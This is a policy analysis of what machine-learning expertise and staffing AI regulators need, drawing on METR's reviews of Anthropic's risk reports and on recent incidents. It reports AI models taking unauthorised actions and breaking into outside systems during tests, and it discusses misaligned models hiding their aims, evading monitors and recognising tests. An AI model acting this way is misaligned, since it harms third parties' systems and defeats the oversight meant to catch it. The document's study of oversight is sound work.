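In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) found that countries faced considerable difficulty in building the capacity to run "sandboxes", in which companies test new AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The same officials may have to help a company innovate, explain the law to it and later enforce that law against it. About 70% of EU countries already had sandboxes for financial technology, and a lack of expertise or money may explain why the rest did not.

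The EU has given these authorities more time by postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Countries could use the delay to hire, though it also gives finance ministries a reason to put off paying for new staff.

### Skill and power side by side

The table compares the three central bodies, using the latest figure available for each.

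| | AI Office (EU) | AI Security Institute (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | Over 140 (mid-2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | No figure |
| Technical staff | Most of about 40 in the safety unit (mid-2026) | Over 100 (mid-2026) | No figure |
| Pay | $55,000–120,000 (2025) | Base salary plus technical allowance (late 2026) | No figure |
| Time to hire | Several months (2025) | No figure | No figure |
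| Funding | €46.5m (2025) | £66m a year (mid-2026) | No figure |
| Computing power | No figure | Priority access to over £1.5bn worth (mid-2026) | No figure |
| Access to models | Can demand it (since August 2026) | Voluntary, before release (2026) | Voluntary, before release (2024) |
| Power to fine developers | Up to 3% of turnover (since August 2026) | None | None |

The staff figures slightly exaggerate Britain's lead over the EU. The AI Office has technologists outside its safety unit and can appoint outside experts, while some of the UK institute's researchers work on long-term problems that a regulator would not need to solve. Even so, the UK institute probably has at least twice as many people who could test an advanced model as the AI Office does.

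If the UK institute gained legal powers, it might lose some of the access it has now. As McCarty's model suggests, AI companies may show more to researchers who can't fine them. But a company can withdraw voluntary access when a test is about to embarrass it, and the public might never learn that it had refused.

Cooperation could close part of the gap. The EU, Britain and the United States belong to an international network that is developing shared methods for evaluating AI, so the AI Office could use tests that the UK institute designed. It would still need its own staff to run them on a model and defend the results against the provider's experts. That need is likely to grow as companies sell more agents, which act on their own over many steps. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment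 that governments are struggling to provide.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Each would therefore need people who can test models, but the proposals differ in how much work they would give those people.

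Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government to approve an advanced model before its release, much as the FDA approves the riskiest medical devices. The FDA spends an average of 2,077 staff hours on each of those reviews. If an AI review took as many hours and companies submitted 30 models a year, the regulator would need about 37 full-time reviewers, roughly the size of the AI Office's safety unit. They would also have to finish each review much faster than the FDA does, because a model may be out of date within months.

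The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch how a company trains and tests a model before release, which is when the OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Unlike Boeing's representatives, they would work for the government. But they would see the same people at the company every day, and when FDA investigators kept returning to the same plant, their clean reports became less reliable. The regulator could rotate evaluators between companies, though they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.

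Six evaluators at each of five companies would total 30, nearly a third the size of the technical staff that the UK institute has built up since 2023. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, leaving some time to recruit the evaluators. The AI Office had about two years between its launch and the start of its enforcement powers, but was still advertising for technologists when those powers took effect.

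## What level and kind of machine-learning expertise do they need?

Bodies that oversee AI need staff with three levels of machine-learning expertise. Almost everyone who works on a case needs working literacy, which is enough knowledge to ask the right questions and follow the answers. A smaller group needs practitioner skill, which is the ability to run existing tests on a model, inspect data and code, and find errors in a firm's technical claims. A few people need research-level skill, which is the ability to do original research on AI safety, design new tests, and judge a safety argument for which no standard method exists.

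The table matches the levels to six tasks. Its entries are judgements, because nobody seems to have measured how an AI regulator's results vary with the skill of its staff.

| Task | Machine-learning level | Other specialists | Can it go outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Working literacy, plus research-level skill for definitions and thresholds | Law, statistics | Advice can, but the decision can't |
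| Reading a developer's safety report | Research-level skill | Security, statistics, and biology where weapons are at issue | A second opinion can |
| Running model evaluations | Practitioner skill for existing tests, research-level skill for new ones | Security, biology, statistics, human factors | Mostly, if staff can repeat a sample |
| Investigating an incident | Practitioner skill, with a researcher on the team | Security, law | Partly |
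| Checking a remedy | Practitioner skill | Security, law | Routine checks can |
| Arguing in court | Working literacy for the lawyers, practitioner skill or more for the witness | Law, statistics | Testimony can |

### Writing rules

Most people who draft an AI rule only need to follow a technical discussion, but a badly chosen definition can change what the law covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such thresholds would fit badly once companies improved their models by other means, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

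Suppose, with invented figures, that one model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and answers immediately, while another took 0.8 × 10²⁵ but works on each question for an hour and gets better results. The presumption covers only the first. The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, but then somebody at the AI Office has to measure them.

Recent evidence supports Caputo's warning. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A regulator that watched only training compute would probably have missed the change.

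Dickinson (2026) takes a more radical position in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that regulators cannot gather the information they would need to write good rules for a fast-moving technology, so courts should apply general law on harm, contracts and fraud instead. This is a strong argument against narrow technical rules but a weaker one against expertise, because a court also needs someone to explain how a model caused harm, and usually hears the case only after the harm is done. An agency can partly address Dickinson's objection by writing duties in general terms and keeping the numbers in guidance that it can change quickly. It then needs at least one researcher who will notice when a number has stopped working.

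### Reading a safety report: METR's review of Anthropic

Reading developers' reports may be the task that most needs research-level skill, though it looks like a job for generalists. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe. It is 186 pages long, according to a commentary with the same title, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated that risk as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

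The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that they reviewed rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of the models themselves. A further claim is that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

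To judge these claims, a reviewer has to know how training shapes a model's behaviour, whether a model can tell when it is being tested, and how often monitoring software misses something. The reviewer also has to understand how the claims depend on each other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance of hidden misalignment and that monitoring fails 20% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a 1% risk, but this assumes that monitoring works as well on a misaligned model as on any other. A model that can hide its aims from testers may also be good at evading monitors. If monitoring would fail 80% of the time against such a model, the risk is 4%. The arithmetic in the first calculation is correct, so a reviewer who checked only that would miss the mistake.

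Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator would need to know these findings as well as the rating, because limited capabilities protect people only until the models improve.

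Jurkovic and colleagues needed material that the public could not see for their review. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

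METR has had more information on other occasions. For its first review of this kind, METR (2025) obtained further evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on an internal review, monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey.

Private material can change the meaning of a public statement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models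 might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a law attached duties to such a threshold, an official who had read only the public report could easily conclude that those duties did not yet apply.

Some faults take less machine-learning knowledge to find than others. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February report criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A good statistician with the survey data could have found all of this. It takes more specialised knowledge to see the main problem METR (2026) raised in a March review: an alignment assessment may be less reliable if the model is aware that it is being tested.

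METR still accepted the February report's conclusion because its own evaluations supported it and there were no public reports of the model automating a key field. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A regulator that only reads what developers send it may therefore reject sound conclusions as well as accept bad ones.

### Could a regulator leave the reading to METR?

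Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it lacks independence, enough staff, and any authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. One member of the team behind its November assessment had declined a job offer from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

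The point about authority is the most serious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities midway through the November project, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A regulator with legal powers could have insisted on the check and seen the evidence without publishing it.

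METR's reviews are still useful as a second opinion, and they are more critical than one would expect from a captured reviewer. But the agency would still need its own staff to judge the reviews, particularly because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Running tests and investigating incidents

Running an existing test is mostly careful software engineering. The evaluator has to connect the model to the right tools, give it enough time, repeat the test and check for cheating. Practitioners can do this, and so can contractors if the agency repeats some of their work. The agency needs a researcher when no test exists for a danger.

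Security engineers are needed throughout. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. Contractors make similar mistakes. In four other incidents, Claude models broke into outside systems because an evaluation built by an Anthropic partner had accidentally left the models connected to the internet.

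The nine runs also show why an evaluation team needs a statistician. They are 21% of the total, but with only 43 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. To tell whether a later model was safer, an official would need many more runs of both models.

Biologists have a narrower role. Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not run on some contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considers this more serious than the change in the misalignment rating that dominated the news. A practitioner without knowledge of biology could have found the gap by checking whether the filters ran on every route into the model, but it would take a biologist to judge whether any of the chats had given dangerous help. Human factors specialists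 could design a trial to test whether people with the model's help get further than people without it.

People who investigate incidents disagree about which specialists should lead. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the AI safety community has largely seen the recent break-ins as a crisis of alignment, and looks for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity experts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents to both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

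If that is right, security engineers working alone might close the hole in the network without changing the model's behaviour, and alignment researchers working alone might correct the behaviour but leave the hole open. An agency should therefore send both from the first day, with a lawyer who can order the company to preserve its logs. Outside experts can help interpret the logs but can't compel anyone to hand them over.

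### Checking a remedy and arguing in court

METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. To check such a fix, a practitioner would repeat the original attack and then try variations, because the fix may block only the exact method that exposed the weakness. A contractor could run the attacks, but the agency should choose some of the variations itself and keep them secret from the company until the test.

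In court, the lawyers need a working knowledge of machine learning, while the witness needs to have done the technical work or be able to reproduce it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the *Chevron* decision, as admitting, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Judges are no longer allowed to do that when they interpret a statute. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Jarkesy* decision also moved some civil penalty cases from agencies' own tribunals to courts with juries, so technical staff may have to persuade jurors who have never seen a model evaluation.

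A professor can testify, and may impress a jury more than an official. But someone at the agency has to prepare the professor and find the weak points in the company's evidence. Research-level skill is essential if the two sides disagree about whether a test measures anything, which is likely while the methods are unsettled.

### How many evaluators would it take?

As an illustration, if developers released 20 models a year and evaluating each one took six people four weeks, the work would take 480 person-weeks. At 44 working weeks a year, that is about 11 full-time evaluators.

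The calculation assumes 24 person-weeks of effort, which is similar to the only published figure. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about 27.5 person-weeks. The assessors held about 15 interviews and analysed internal data, but they studied only one question at one company. A regulator that gave the same attention to cyberattacks, biological weapons, misalignment and automated research for each of 20 models would need 50 evaluators.

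Twenty releases a year is too low a figure for late 2026. Google DeepMind alone released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. That is about 30 a year, though those weeks may have been unusually busy. If three developers each released models at that rate, there would be about 90 releases a year.

| Assumptions | Person-weeks a year | Full-time evaluators |
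|---|---|---|
| 20 releases, six people for four weeks each | 480 | 11 |
| 20 releases, 27.5 person-weeks each | 550 | 13 |
| 20 releases, 27.5 person-weeks on each of four risks | 2,200 | 50 |
| 90 releases, six people for four weeks each | 2,160 | 49 |
| 90 releases, a full review for 15 and two person-weeks for each of the others | 510 | 12 |

Sorting the releases makes the most difference. A regulator can keep up with 90 releases using about as many people as in the original estimate if it fully reviews only the models that are clearly more capable or work in a new way. Experienced staff should do the sorting, because a short check may wrongly clear a model that needed a full review.

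An agency can also review companies instead of individual releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Such a team, like the evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies, would not have to grow with every new release.

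The totals in the table leave out managers, lawyers, security engineers and anyone held in reserve for incidents. They are also calculated as if work arrived evenly. Eleven evaluators can staff only one six-person review at a time, so if five developers released models in the same month, four would have to wait or the agency would have to borrow people.

### A few top researchers or many literate generalists?

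Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the best argument for hiring researchers in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies' claims are also too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. An outside investigator therefore has to form hypotheses and invent ways to test them, which is closer to science than to auditing. If a regulator has nobody who can find the flaw in an argument, hiring more people who can only follow it won't make up for that.

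The case for generalists is that most of the work does not require a researcher. Someone has to draft information requests, notice when an answer avoids the question, keep the evidence in order and explain findings to commissioners. Researchers who had to do all this would have little time for research. Generalists are also cheaper. A budget of $6m a year would pay for six researchers at $1m each, which top AI companies easily pay, or 50 other staff at $120,000, the top of the range in the AI Office's recent adverts.

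A body of 40 might reasonably have five researchers, 20 practitioners, and 15 lawyers and other specialists with working literacy in machine learning. Having more than one or two researchers matters more than the exact split, because researchers need colleagues who can find mistakes in their work. As another check, Cotra suggests publishing as much of the evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators. That would help a small agency most, though companies' trade secrets limit how much it could publish.

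### One central body or experts in every regulator?

Research-level experts are too scarce to divide among many regulators. If ten sector regulators each hired two evaluators, none could staff a six-person evaluation, while the same 20 people in one body could run three at once. A single body could also test a model once for all ten sectors, instead of each regulator testing it separately because products in its sector use it.

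But a central body knows little about hospitals or banks. Suppose a company builds a triage tool on a general-purpose model. Central staff could test whether users can get the model to ignore its instructions. The medical regulator would be better able to find out whether the tool misses heart attacks in older women, and what a busy nurse does when it is wrong. Caputo describes a layered system of this kind, in which rules for the most advanced models supplement sector rules and let sector regulators concentrate on what they know best.

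The sensible division is to put machine-learning researchers and large-scale testing in a central body, practitioners in the regulators of sectors where errors can kill or ruin people, and a working knowledge of machine learning in every regulator. The central body and the sector regulators have to stay in contact. When a developer changes the model underlying a medical triage tool, for example, the central body should tell the medical regulator, which can then repeat its own tests on the tool.

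Small regulators can borrow help while they build a team. In *Working with Technologists*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2025), all former technology chiefs at US federal agencies, advise state regulators to ask their state's digital service team for help, borrow staff from other agencies or universities, or invite academics to take up their questions. This works for a single investigation, but a regulator that faces AI cases every month will soon exhaust other organisations' willingness to help.

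### Can AI tools stand in for scarce experts?

AI tools can already do some of the work. METR (2026) found that AI agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify. That is often true of writing the code for a test, but not of judging whether a safety argument is sound, because nobody can check an argument by running it.

Searching records is the most obvious use. After the break-ins by Claude models, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Reading those at one minute each would have taken people about 87 person-years, assuming 40 hours a week for 44 weeks a year, which is more staff time than any AI regulator could spare.

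In an earlier search, in July, Anthropic used an AI agent to look for transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and scanned about 141,000. The agent missed a set that should have been included. Staff noticed in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in that set, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

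Rereading a random sample of the 141,000 would not have exposed the error, because the missing transcripts were not among them. A regulator would have to compare the search with an independent list of test runs, such as the records of who used the company's computers. It could also plant known incidents. If a tool finds all 50 planted incidents, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than 6% of incidents like them, but this test doesn't show how well the tool finds other kinds of incident.

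The choice of tool raises a conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the company's misalignment assessment. The review may catch errors, but it is weak evidence of whether Claude is trustworthy. METR's analysts mostly used free access to Anthropic's models for data analysis in their November assessment. A regulator should pay for its own tools and examine each company with another developer's model, although models trained in similar ways may miss the same problems.

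Agencies will also have to defend their tools in court. Caputo reports that US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, several hundred of them "high-impact". Caputo proposes that each agency keep a file on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of every AI system used in a decision, and that judges defer to agencies that have audited their tools properly. Practitioners would have to do those audits. AI tools therefore reduce the work of reading and coding most, but add some work for the people who can tell when a tool is wrong.

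### How quickly the knowledge ages

METR's figures suggest that in the year to October 2026, Anthropic's models made about as much progress as they would have made in two years at the earlier rate. An expert who left the company a year ago may know its methods well but have little experience of what its models can now do. Tests go out of date at a similar speed. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based evaluations have "saturated": models now score so well on them that they can't be used to distinguish between models.

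Other knowledge lasts longer. A statistician's understanding of small samples, a security engineer's habit of asking what a machine can access, and a lawyer's sense of what a judge will believe are about as useful as they were five years ago. An agency can hire people for these skills and then teach them the current tools.

Evaluators learn current tools best by using them, and they probably need recent practice even more than drug inspectors do. An agency could give them a day a week to try new models and methods, which would raise the number of evaluators needed in the original calculation from 11 to about 14. Without that day, the agency would soon be paying experts to run tests that every new model passes, though finance ministries may see cutting it as an easy saving.
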